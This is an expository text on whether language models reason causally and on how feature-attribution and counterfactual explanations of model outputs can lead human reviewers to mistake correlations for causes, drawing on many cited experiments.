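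This ability is useful because a reviewer could ask a language model whether a pattern has a known explanation, as they might ask a well-read colleague. But a model that only repeats what people have written can't determine whether a newly found pattern is causal. Matej Zečević and colleagues (2023) call such models "causal parrots". To find out whether a model can do more, researchers have to give it problems whose answers are not in its training text.

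### Working out causes that are not in the text

Haoang Chi and colleagues (2024) tested language models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, on causal questions based on articles that had appeared after the models' training. The models did markedly worse on these than on older sets of questions. Zhijing Jin and colleagues (2023) tested logic alone by describing variables called A, B and C and asking which causal claims follow from their correlations. For example, if A and B are each associated with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden variables, C must be an effect of both. The 17 language models they tested did hardly better than chance. After further training on such problems, some models did very well, but they failed again when the researchers changed the letters or the wording.

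Newer models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, do better on this test but are far from perfect. In 2025 Kacper Kadziołka and Saber Salehkaleybar reported clear gains for OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R models over earlier ones. Wentao Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model accepts most of the valid claims and few invalid ones. Qwen3-32B scored 32.7 when they just asked the question and 48.3 when they told it to organise the given facts into a graph first, so the score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

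On simpler problems, some models reason much as people do. Hannah Dettki and colleagues (2025) gave people and four language models problems in which two causes can produce the same effect. As with the blocks on the blicket detector, someone who learns that one cause is present should consider the other less likely. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus made this inference, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not.

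Language models can also make the same mistakes as people. Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) turned the blicket detector into a text game in which a model chooses which objects to put on the machine. The models usually worked out the rule when any one blicket was enough to switch the machine on. Like human adults, they had trouble when it took two blickets together. The models were intervening, so a lack of experimental data doesn't explain the failure. They did better when the researchers had them list possible rules and cross out those that the results contradicted.

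Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their force test on three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, and an "outcome" for ten of them, and had to predict the other outcomes. The outcomes were the strength of the force, but the prompt did not mention this. In the sample prompt, the outcomes are close to 0.0212 divided by the squared distance from the sun, so someone who thought of gravity would only have to find the constant. Most of the models' predictions were poor.

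All of these models can recite Newton's law, so they must have failed to recognise that it applied or to calculate with it. The test covered only five solar systems and required the models to write out hundreds of numerical answers as text. It is little evidence of what the same models could do with a calculator or a hint.

In the 2026 debate, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman concludes that language models are better at noticing when one event often comes before another than at causal logic that carries over to new settings. She also cites research in which models could define a concept correctly but struggled to apply it. However, the two studies she cites on weak causal logic date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since released much stronger models. Even the 2025 tests used models that are now more than a year old. The scores from those tests show which skills to test separately,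 but they are a poor guide to how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

### When models call a correlation a cause

A model may be able to reason about causes when a problem calls for it and still use causal language carelessly. María Victoria Carro and colleagues tested for this carelessness in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024). They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write news headlines for summaries of research that had found only a correlation, then checked whether the headlines claimed that one thing caused the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this mistake least often. The models made it more often when the prompt suggested that the user already believed in a causal link, especially GPT-4o mini.

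It is hard to tell from a model's headlines whether it can distinguish correlation from causation, because models learn from human writers, who also exaggerate in headlines. A model may write a causal headline to imitate the usual style, even if it would answer correctly when asked whether the study proved causation. People who read only the headline see the same causal claim either way.

In 2025 Carro and colleagues turned to the task psychologists use to study the illusion of causality in people. They wrote 1,000 medical scenarios in which the information did not support a causal link and asked language models to judge how effective the supposed cause was. All the models they tested reported effects that the data did not support. In the earlier example with 100 patients, avoiding this mistake takes two divisions and a subtraction, which any of these models can do when asked. A reviewer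 who uses a language model to assess a pattern should therefore ask it to compare the cases with and without the supposed cause, then check the numbers it uses.

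## What explanations of a model's output say

The researchers in the pneumonia study found the asthma rule because they could read it. With a more complicated model, a reviewer usually sees the output alongside an explanation that a separate program calculated. Two common kinds are feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the prediction, and counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output.

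### Sharing out a prediction

The best-known attribution method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. By 2021 it was one of the most used methods for explaining predictions, especially in biology and medicine, according to *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021). It borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among the players. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. Feature i gets the share

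φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those features are known. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The second is the change in the average prediction when i becomes known too. Suppose someone reveals the features one at a time in random order. A feature's share is the average change in the prediction when it is revealed.

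Suppose a model predicts pay like this:

predicted pay = £25,000 + £20,000 for renting a penthouse + £10,000 for a degree

If 10% of people rent a penthouse and 40% have a degree, the average prediction is £31,000. Tom has neither, so the model predicts £25,000 for him, and SHAP has to divide up a difference of −£6,000. There are only two possible orders. For now, treat the two features as independent:

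| Order | Prediction at each step | Penthouse | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penthouse first | £31,000, £29,000, £25,000 | −£2,000 | −£4,000 |
| Degree first | £31,000, £27,000, £25,000 | −£2,000 | −£4,000 |

The explanation for Tom is therefore minus £2,000 for the penthouse and minus £4,000 for the degree. The two orders give the same result because this model is a plain sum. If the features interacted, the orders would give different results and SHAP would average them.

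The shares always add up to the difference from the average. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, does not guarantee this, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley's formula has this property together with two others: a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more to every combination. But the proof takes v(S) as given, so someone still has to decide what the model "predicts" when only some of the features are known.

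Exact shares also take a lot of computation. The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, so general-purpose software uses a random sample of them. A faster exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

Tom's shares are easy to misread. His share for not having a degree is −£4,000, but getting one would add £10,000 to his predicted pay. The share is smaller because SHAP compares him with the average person, and 60% of people don't have a degree either. If only 1% of people had one, his share would shrink to −£100, although the model would still add £10,000 for a degree.

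### Changing the input

A counterfactual explanation for Tom might read, "If you had rented a penthouse, the model would have predicted £45,000." Programs that generate these explanations typically search for a small change that moves the prediction past some threshold. If the threshold is £40,000 and the program may change only one feature, it has to pick the penthouse, because a degree would raise the prediction only to £35,000. The attribution ranks the degree first, but both explanations are correct about the model.

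Neither shows Tom how to earn more. If people move into penthouses because they are highly paid, and not the other way round, moving into one would raise the model's prediction for Tom but not his pay. The degree may be a better idea, but the reasons to think so come from knowledge of the labour market, not from the explanation.

### When features go together

Tom's shares relied on the assumption that penthouses and degrees are independent. SHAP's general-purpose approximations make the same assumption, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022). But suppose everyone who rents a penthouse has a degree, and the percentages stay at 10% and 40%.

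There are two ways to fill in the value of a feature that has not been revealed yet. The interventional method draws the value from the whole population, regardless of what is already known about the person. The conditional method draws it from people who share the known features, so learning that Tom has no degree also rules out the penthouse, and the prediction immediately falls to £25,000.

| Method | Penthouse | Degree |
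|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −£2,000 | −£4,000 |
| Conditional | −£1,333 | −£4,667 |

The conditional method can give a share to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model adds £20,000 for the penthouse and nothing for a degree. The average prediction is then £27,000, and Tom's prediction is £2,000 below it. The interventional method assigns the whole −£2,000 to the penthouse, but the conditional method assigns −£1,000 to each of the two features.

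The interventional method has a different problem. It calculates predictions for people who don't exist, such as penthouse tenants without a degree. This is harmless if the model simply adds up the effects of its inputs, but a more complex model's predictions for such people may be meaningless because its training data included no similar cases. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn that this can make explanations misleading, especially if the model relies on interactions.

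*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case. Two features are exact copies of each other, neither is related to the outcome, and the model's prediction is the first minus the second, which is always zero on real data. A common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its values among the cases and see how much the error grows. After the first feature is shuffled, it no longer matches its copy, and the mean squared error rises from 1 to 3. The feature looks important, although knowing it would not help anyone predict the outcome.

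Chen and colleagues present a choice between describing the model and describing the data. The interventional method stays closer to the model, while the conditional method stays closer to the data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two methods agree only when the features are independent, so reporting "the Shapley value" of a feature without naming the method leaves it unclear which quantity is meant.

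The credit each feature gets also depends on the case used for comparison. In the taxonomy's example, a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Each feature gets half the credit if both are 0 in the comparison case, but the second gets all of it if only the second is 0.

### Several methods, one prediction

Data scientists regularly see explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

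The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news items by topic, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. This is a strict measure, since two lists with the same 11 words would score zero if one were shifted by a single place. But that strictness doesn't easily explain the results on COMPAS, a dataset that describes American defendants using only seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

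Some methods agree, such as LIME and a version of SHAP, whose rankings of regions in photographs had a correlation of 0.90. But when two methods that use the network's gradients (how its output responds to tiny changes in each pixel) ranked individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

According to the taxonomy, many of these comparisons are unfair because the methods calculate different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to match. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it helps a reviewer only if the explanation is labelled with the quantity it gives and the reviewer can tell which quantity the decision requires.

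Ewald and colleagues took a model that predicts daily bike rentals well (it accounts for 90% of the variation in the test data) and ranked its features in two ways. They measured how much worse the predictions got when they shuffled a feature's values, and how much worse they got when they retrained the model without that feature. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records were among the top six in both rankings, but in a different order. If two features carry much the same information, shuffling one can make a model's predictions much worse if the model relies on it, while retraining without it makes little difference because the new model can use the other. Which ranking is useful depends on whether someone wants to know what this model relies on or which measurements they could stop collecting.

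Krishna and colleagues showed two conflicting explanations of a model's output to people who work with such explanations. In 86% of the responses, people chose between them by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### What a short list leaves out

The data scientists in the interviews typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features. That is nearly all the features in COMPAS, but less than 2% of those in ISOLET, a collection of spoken letters with 617 measurements per recording.

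A short list of cues can explain very little of a model's output. The model that combines 1,001 weak cues gave a probability of 96% when 521 cues pointed to yes and 480 to no. All the shares are the same size, so a program that lists the top ten has to pick them arbitrarily. Even if all ten point to yes, together they would raise the probability from 50% to only 69%, and the list would leave out the 480 cues that point to no. Most real models weight their features less evenly, so a short list will usually cover more than this. A reviewer can check how much a list covers by comparing the sum of the listed shares with the sum of the rest, if the software displays both.

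### Equally accurate models

An explanation can also be correct about the model and still depend on which model the developers happened to choose. Suppose every penthouse has a roof terrace and no other home does. A model that adds £20,000 for the terrace and nothing for the penthouse makes the same predictions as the original, so no test on real homes can show which model is better. But under the interventional method, Tom's −£2,000 is now for the missing terrace, and the counterfactual explanation mentions a terrace instead of a penthouse.

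*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon effect as the existence of several models that are similarly accurate but calculate their predictions differently. The statistician Leo Breiman named it after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how much the choice of model affects explanations. The study trained five kinds of model (four based on decision trees, plus logistic regression) on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP values only for cases in which all five made the same yes/no prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 pairwise comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. The top three features differed by at least one in 76.8% of comparisons, though only 8.0% had none in common.

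Explanations differed most between tree models and logistic regression, with an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.68 between two tree models. On a dataset about income, the top features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation for one tree model, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor checking for sex discrimination could therefore see sex among the top features for one model and not the other, even when both models made the same prediction.

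These figures probably overstate the problem for models that are equally good. Logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time on average, while the tree models ranged from 81.8% to 82.7%. Two models can also agree on "yes" while one gives a probability of 51% and the other 95%. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, so its size depends on the method of explanation.

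Even networks of the same design can produce different explanations. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained networks in groups of 100 that differed only in random details of training, such as the starting weights or the order of the cases. On ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letters, the networks were right about 86% of the time, with a standard deviation of one to two percentage points. Among networks of similar accuracy that had recognised the same letter in the same recording, the features identified as most important could differ. In the non-image datasets, the starting weights generally made the biggest difference. Apicella and colleagues caution that differing attributions do not prove that the networks work differently inside.

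One remedy is to train several models and trust an explanation only if they agree on it. Thackshanaramana calculated the average correlation between the explanations from four models and checked it against a fifth. The fifth model's explanation agreed 89.2% of the time when the average was above 0.7, but only 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. This check can keep a reviewer from trusting an explanation that depends on the choice of model, but the reviewer could still mistake a correlation for a cause. For example, the explanations from several accurate models of the pneumonia records could all have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk.

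### The prediction-explanation fallacy

Scientists face the same problem when they use a model to learn how something works. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) names the mistake of using a model built to predict as well as possible to explain a phenomenon, without considering what was sacrificed for prediction.

Del Giudice gives two reasons why this goes wrong. First, developers often make such models unrealistic on purpose, because a biased model can predict better, as Shmueli's formula showed. Other models are too complex for anyone to interpret. Second, models trained on the same data can predict equally well but be biased in different ways, so they suggest conflicting explanations.

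The penthouse and its terrace show how both can happen at once. Suppose the two nearly always go together, and the developers penalise large weights to keep the model from overfitting. One common penalty tends to keep one feature and drop the other, while another splits the weight about equally between them. Either penalty may improve the predictions, but a researcher who reads the weights as findings about what people pay for will conclude from the first that only one feature matters and from the second that both do. Neither conclusion follows, because the developers chose the penalty to reduce prediction error.

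Tom's case shows how each of the three causal readings that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* collected from applied papers can fail:

| Reading | Applied to Tom | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The feature caused the prediction | Having no degree lowered his predicted pay | The conditional method can give the degree a share even if the model ignores it |
| Raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by its share | A degree would add £4,000 to the prediction | It would add £10,000 |
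| One feature matters more than another for the thing itself | Degrees matter more for pay than penthouses do | The order depends partly on how common each one is |

The first two readings are only about the model, and a reviewer with access to it can check them by changing the input and running it again. The third is about the world, and settling it requires a separate causal model.

### What attributions are good for

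Attributions help developers find faults in a model because they describe the model and not the world. Molnar and colleagues demonstrate this with a model trained on a small sample in which the 20 features and the outcome were all random numbers. The model learned coincidences in that sample. Shuffling the features in new data did not make its predictions any worse, so by that measure no feature mattered. But SHAP showed that the model was using many of them. A developer who sees both results knows that the model relies on noise.

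Attributions can expose shortcuts in the same way. In the COVID-19 study, maps of the important regions led DeGrave and colleagues to suspect that the model relied on the left and right markers, which they then tested by swapping the markers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model.

Researchers can also test whether an attribution method finds shortcuts at all. According to the taxonomy, Bastings and colleagues planted telltale words in training texts, made sure the model had learned to use them, and checked whether each method ranked those words near the top. Ross and colleagues used attributions during training. They marked the parts of the input that should not matter and penalised the model for responding to them, which steered it away from reasons they already knew to be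 wrong.

Not every method passes such tests. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, which destroys everything a network has learned. An explanation of the network should then change substantially, but the images produced by guided backpropagation, a popular method, did not. These images may look convincing to a reviewer because they highlight the outlines of objects, which are in the picture regardless of what the network has learned.

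Debugging also assumes that the developer wants to find the fault. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real cases, yet LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations of them. Both tools query the model with unrealistic combinations of features, so a model that detects these combinations can give unbiased predictions for them and discriminate only against real people. Developers have no reason to fool themselves this way, but an outside auditor who receives only the explanations can't rule it out.

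## How reviewers turn explanations into causal beliefs

Tom's counterfactual explanation is correct about the model, but it doesn't show that renting a penthouse would raise his pay. Researchers have tested in several experiments whether people distinguish the two claims.

### Advice for Tom

Tešić and Hahn recruited 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise Tom on nine factors, one at a time, and divided them at random into three groups. A control group of 30 read nothing about AI. A prediction group of 31 read that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. An explanation group of 32 read the same prediction and an explanation for each factor. One factor was owning an office plant, and its explanation was that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned one.

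For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more, which is a question about association. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom get it in the hope of a higher salary, which depends on what they think it would cause. Someone who distinguishes association from causation should rate the penthouse high on the first question and low on the second.

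The explanation group gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both), while the control and prediction groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.74). But the explanation group's ratings of how well the factors predict pay were not significantly higher than the prediction group's (p = 0.36). The explanations made people more willing to act on a factor without clearly changing how well they thought it predicted pay. The increase came from seven of the factors, such as the penthouse and the office plant. Recommendations for the other two, a degree and the employment sector, did not change significantly, probably because participants already rated them highly.

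The effect was small, with differences between the groups accounting for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. This figure matches a calculation over all 837 ratings, nine per person, so the variation also includes the large differences between factors such as a degree and a plant. Tešić and Hahn considered the experiment too small to detect such an effect reliably and repeated it with 271 people. The explanations again raised the recommendations but not the expectations. This time the recommendations of the control and prediction groups also differed (p = 0.02), so mentioning an AI system may have an effect by itself.

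Recommendations are an indirect measure of causal belief. Participants rated whether Tom should get an office plant in the hope of raising his pay, not whether office plants raise pay. They were told to assume that he had the money and time, which keeps those constraints out of the answer but also means he has little to lose by trying. Someone who thinks a plant probably does nothing might still recommend one.

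Tešić and Hahn also invented the explanations. For every factor, the explanation group read that changing it alone would have raised the prediction above £30,000. A real model would rarely respond this way to nine different factors. The prediction group read that they did not know how important each factor was to the system. The explanation group therefore had more information as well as different wording, and the experiment can't show which of the two raised the ratings.

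### Scatterplots and warnings

In the second experiment, about half of the participants in each group also read a note about correlation and causation. The explanation group's version said that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors might not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations were also about these correlations. Participants read the note on a separate page and saw a reminder before answering the questions.

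Among people who saw explanations, those who also read the note gave weaker recommendations (p = 0.01). Their ratings no longer differed significantly from those of the prediction group, though this doesn't prove that the note removed the whole effect. Some participants may also have taken the note as a hint about which answers the researchers wanted.

A warning may work less well when everything on the screen looks sensible. Law, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, studied software that answers "why" questions about data. Their example is a feature of Tableau, a program for making charts. When asked why Massachusetts students have high average maths scores, it suggested the state's low teenage pregnancy rate.

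The researchers collected 258 variables about American states and generated causal claims from pairs with a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7. They had 100 people judge 90 of these claims. All 20 people who judged the claim that low employment might lead to poverty found it reasonable. But 18 of 20 found it unreasonable that a lack of internet access might lead to more older people losing all their teeth.

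In the main study, 200 other people each rated nine claims, of which three were reasonable, three unreasonable and three hard to judge. Some people saw only the claims, while others also saw a scatterplot, a sentence describing the correlation, or a warning that correlation is not causation. The table gives their average agreement, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

| What participants saw | Unreasonable claims | Hard to judge | Reasonable claims |
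|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | −1.44 | 0.04 | 1.95 |
| Claim and scatterplot | −0.47 | 0.87 | 2.04 |
| Claim, scatterplot and description | −0.26 | 1.20 | 2.13 |
| All of these and the warning | −0.55 | 0.62 | 1.65 |

The scatterplot made the unreasonable and hard-to-judge claims significantly more convincing. Adding the warning to the scatterplot significantly lowered agreement only with the reasonable claims. Even with the warning, people who saw the scatterplot rejected the unreasonable claims less firmly than people who saw no scatterplot.

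Finding a claim more plausible after seeing a scatterplot is partly reasonable, because a cause and its effect are usually correlated. A correlation is therefore some evidence for the claim, but it is weak evidence if a program searched for it. The 258 variables form 33,153 pairs, and 1,522 of those pairs were correlated strongly enough to qualify. With so many pairs to choose from, a program will often find an impressive scatterplot for a claim that makes no sense.

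At the end, all participants saw a scatterplot of child mortality against an unnamed variable X and rated whether the plot implied that X contributed to Mississippi's high child mortality. Because X was unnamed, they couldn't rely on common sense. People who had seen the warning still agreed on average (1.02), though less than the others (1.60 to 1.88). When asked why, 46% of all participants cited the correlation itself.

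Law and colleagues then repeated the study with 200 new people, using only reasonable claims. The warning no longer significantly affected agreement with the claims or answers to the question about X. Participants also trusted the system more, and only 35 noticed a flaw in its reasoning, compared with 97 in the first study. The researchers suspect that people ignored the warning because the system seemed reliable. They didn't test this directly, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that the warning had none.

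Tešić and Hahn's list, like the claims in Law's first study, included items that most people would find silly, so it is unclear how well their note would work alongside explanations that all look sensible. The data quality in Law's first study was also poor, and the researchers discarded 123 people's answers and recruited replacements. They never tested the warning without the scatterplot and the description.

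### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

People also misunderstand what explanations show about the model. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw explanations of simple models that predicted disease risk from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index. The researchers chose models that anyone can read directly, so they could make sure every explanation was accurate.

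For each explanation, participants judged one statement that they could check against it and one that they could not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. It shows whether glucose was the most important measurement. But it doesn't show the direction of each measurement's effect on the prediction, so a reader can't tell from it whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would increase or decrease the predicted risk.

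When an explanation settled whether a statement was true, participants judged the statement correctly 68% of the time with the bar chart, 85% with a plot of how the prediction changes with two measurements, 53% with counterfactual explanations and 50% with the model's own structure. They did much worse on statements that the explanations left open. The best result there was 39%, with counterfactual explanations, while guessing among the three answers would give 33%. With the bar chart and the model's structure, people who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

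The task may exaggerate the problem, because the statements suggested the wrong inference and some people may avoid answering "cannot infer". But it also shows how outside knowledge can affect how people read an explanation. Many people know that a high body mass index goes with a higher risk of diabetes, so they might answer "true" even though the chart doesn't show it. Xuan and colleagues did not test whether this was why people answered incorrectly.

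In interviews reported in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four of the participants used a feature's share of the current prediction to conclude whether someone should increase or decrease that feature. The share doesn't show which change would help. For example, suppose a model predicts the highest pay for people who sleep seven hours, and lower pay the further someone is from seven. Someone who sleeps five hours and someone who sleeps nine can both have a negative share for sleep, but more sleep would raise the prediction only for the first.

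The interviewees also assumed that a pattern they saw for one applicant would hold for others. With the salary model, that would mean advising the person who sleeps nine hours to sleep more because more sleep helped the person who sleeps five. *Explanation Navigator* proposes correcting such misreadings through guided conversation. A reviewer who misreads the model this way and then treats it as a description of the world makes two mistakes, and a note about correlation addresses only the second.

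### Graduates at the job centre

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a more realistic experiment, which ran from October 2019 to June 2020 at a public employment service in the EU. As part of their job, counsellors there rate how likely each newly registered person is to remain unemployed for a year or more. In the experiment, they received a model's rating of low, medium or high risk, which they could keep or change. At three of the six job centres, chosen at random, the 79 counsellors also saw six features selected by SHAP. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres saw only the rating and the risk score. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

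The researchers then looked for a feature on which the model and the counsellors disagreed. They used the records from the centres without explanations, rather than asking counsellors what they believed, to find which features went with a high-risk rating by the model and which went with counsellors changing the rating. College education stood out because the model tended to rate graduates as higher risk, while the counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings.

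The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. Counsellors who saw explanations were less accurate than those who did not, by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six features shown and by 13.9 points when it was. For the centres without explanations, the researchers worked out which features the screen would have shown. Displaying college education was therefore associated with a further drop of 10.4 points (95% confidence interval roughly 4.5 to 16.3).

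A rating that a counsellor keeps is exactly as accurate as the model, so the explanations could reduce accuracy only by affecting which high-risk ratings counsellors lowered, or how many. Consistent with this, the additional drop was about 21 points among the ratings counsellors changed and about 5 points, not significantly different from zero, among those they kept. These figures call for caution because the explanations may have influenced which ratings counsellors changed.

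Wan and colleagues call the problem causal overattribution. In their account, the explanation draws attention to a feature that conflicts with the counsellor's beliefs and away from other relevant features, so the counsellor gives that feature too much weight as a cause. This is an interpretation, since they did not measure what the counsellors thought caused unemployment. A counsellor might instead have seen college education listed as a risk, decided the model was unreliable, and paid less attention to its rating. That would also lower accuracy, even if the counsellor formed no causal belief about the candidate.

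The counsellors and the model could also both have been right. College education may help people find work even if graduates who register at a job centre stay unemployed longer than other people with similar records. This could happen if graduates who find work easily rarely need to register, much as the clinic's records left out healthy people in the town. The counsellors' task was to predict, so they needed the association, and a correct belief about the effect of education could have made their predictions worse. Wan and colleagues recommend telling counsellors why the model might associate college education with a higher risk, and giving them feedback on the accuracy of their ratings, which these counsellors did not receive.

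The researchers randomised six centres rather than the 5,728 individual cases, which weakens the evidence. There are only 20 ways to choose three of the six centres, so a test that compares the actual result with those the other choices would have given can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.1, however large the effect. Comparing cases with and without college education on the screen removes any general difference in accuracy between the centres, but the centres may also differ in how well they assess graduates.

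The researchers found the conflict in the data and then used some of the same data to measure its effect, so the result is more likely to be a coincidence than if they had named the feature in advance. The candidates' first year after registration also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed which people stayed unemployed. Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period of the trial and accept that a counsellor's disagreement could improve decisions elsewhere if the counsellor has information that the model lacks, as in the case of the professor's broken leg.

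### Why an explanation can look like a cause

One likely reason is the wording, since people often judge causes by imagining what would have happened otherwise. In an example from Tešić and Hahn, a runner takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if they know the runner could have taken one without this side effect. A sentence about what the model would have predicted if Tom had rented a penthouse has the same form, so it may prompt the same kind of judgement about his salary.

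In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict whether an app would judge people to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. During training, some read causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank five units. Others read counterfactual explanations, such as that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk three, and others read none. In a later test without explanations, the counterfactual group predicted the app's decisions better than the group that had read none, but no better than the causal group. The counterfactual group was more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group, and trusted them more.

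The experiment did not test whether either wording creates false causal beliefs, and drinking does affect blood alcohol. Nobody has isolated the effect of the wording in Tom's case either. A suitable test would give two groups the same information and change only the sentence. One group could read that the system would have predicted a higher salary for Tom if he had rented a penthouse. The other could read that the system predicts higher salaries for people like Tom who rent a penthouse.

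SHAP lists features without words like "if" or "because", but Wan and colleagues argue that people still read the list causally. This reading can be justified in special cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions methods studied by Janzing and colleagues that allow it if the model closely approximates the average outcome for given features and the user has correctly specified which variables affect which. A reviewer can't tell from the list alone whether these conditions hold.

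The length of the list may also affect reviewers' causal beliefs. The job-centre model used 95 features, but the counsellors saw only six. Since people tend to prefer explanations with few causes, as Lombrozo found with alien diagnoses, a short list could seem like a complete account of why someone is at risk. Tešić and Hahn similarly suspect that explanations involving several factors would change causal beliefs less than their single-factor ones did, though readers would probably take longer to process them and like them less. None of these experiments both varied the number of features and measured causal beliefs, so this remains a conjecture.

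There is better evidence that an explanation makes a correlation look causal. Myint et al. (2018), in *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, used a quiz in a 2013 online course on data analysis. Students read about a survey that had found a strong relationship between smoking and lung cancer, and had to say what type of analysis it was. Some of them, chosen at random, also read a sentence suggesting that the relationship exists because cigarette smoke contains substances that make lung cells cancerous.

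The correct answer was "inferential", the course's term for an analysis that generalises an association from a sample to a larger population. The extra sentence described a mechanism but did not change how the researchers had collected the data. Among 5,088 students, 31.8% of those who read the extra sentence chose "causal", compared with 16.6% of those who did not. Among 437 students in a later run of the course, the figures were 34.2% and 14.3%.

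Smoking does cause lung cancer, so these students' only mistake was about what kind of analysis the survey was. Myint et al. expect a smaller effect for a less familiar relationship. They did not test how the extra sentence changed the students' thinking, and the quiz did not involve AI. A reviewer looking at a list of features usually has to come up with their own story, for example that employers avoid older applicants. The quiz doesn't show whether such a story has the same effect as one people are given.

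An earlier analysis of the job-centre experiment offers indirect evidence that it might. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) used the counsellors' ratings to infer which features they treated as strong causes of unemployment. When these features appeared in the explanation, the counsellors became relatively more confident in their final ratings. The paper calls this confirmation bias and the extra confidence unwarranted. Some of that confidence could be reasonable, because a model that learned the same pattern from past records is evidence that the association exists. But the association doesn't show whether being over 56, for example, itself keeps people out of work.

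## When reviewers trust too much, and when trust is justified

A counsellor at the job centre could compare the six listed features with the person they were advising, but had no way to check whether the model had weighed the other 89 sensibly. Most reviewers of complex models are in this position. When a pattern involves too many variables for anyone to see, reviewers can only judge the explanation they are shown, which can be convincing even when the prediction is wrong.

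A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the story may help. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases. Its explanation looks sensible to the reviewer in 90% of the cases where the model is right and in 80% of the cases where it is wrong:

P(right given a sensible explanation) = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.16) ≈ 0.82

P(right given an odd explanation) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04) ≈ 0.67

A sensible explanation should therefore raise the reviewer's confidence only from 80% to 82%. After an odd explanation, the model is still right two times out of three, so overruling it helps only if the reviewer is right more often than that on such cases. Explanations would be far more useful if they rarely looked sensible when the model was wrong. If that happened 5% of the time instead of 80%, a sensible explanation would raise the probability that the model is right to almost 99%.

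Length alone can make an explanation more convincing. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people a language model's answers with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

### Relying too much and too little

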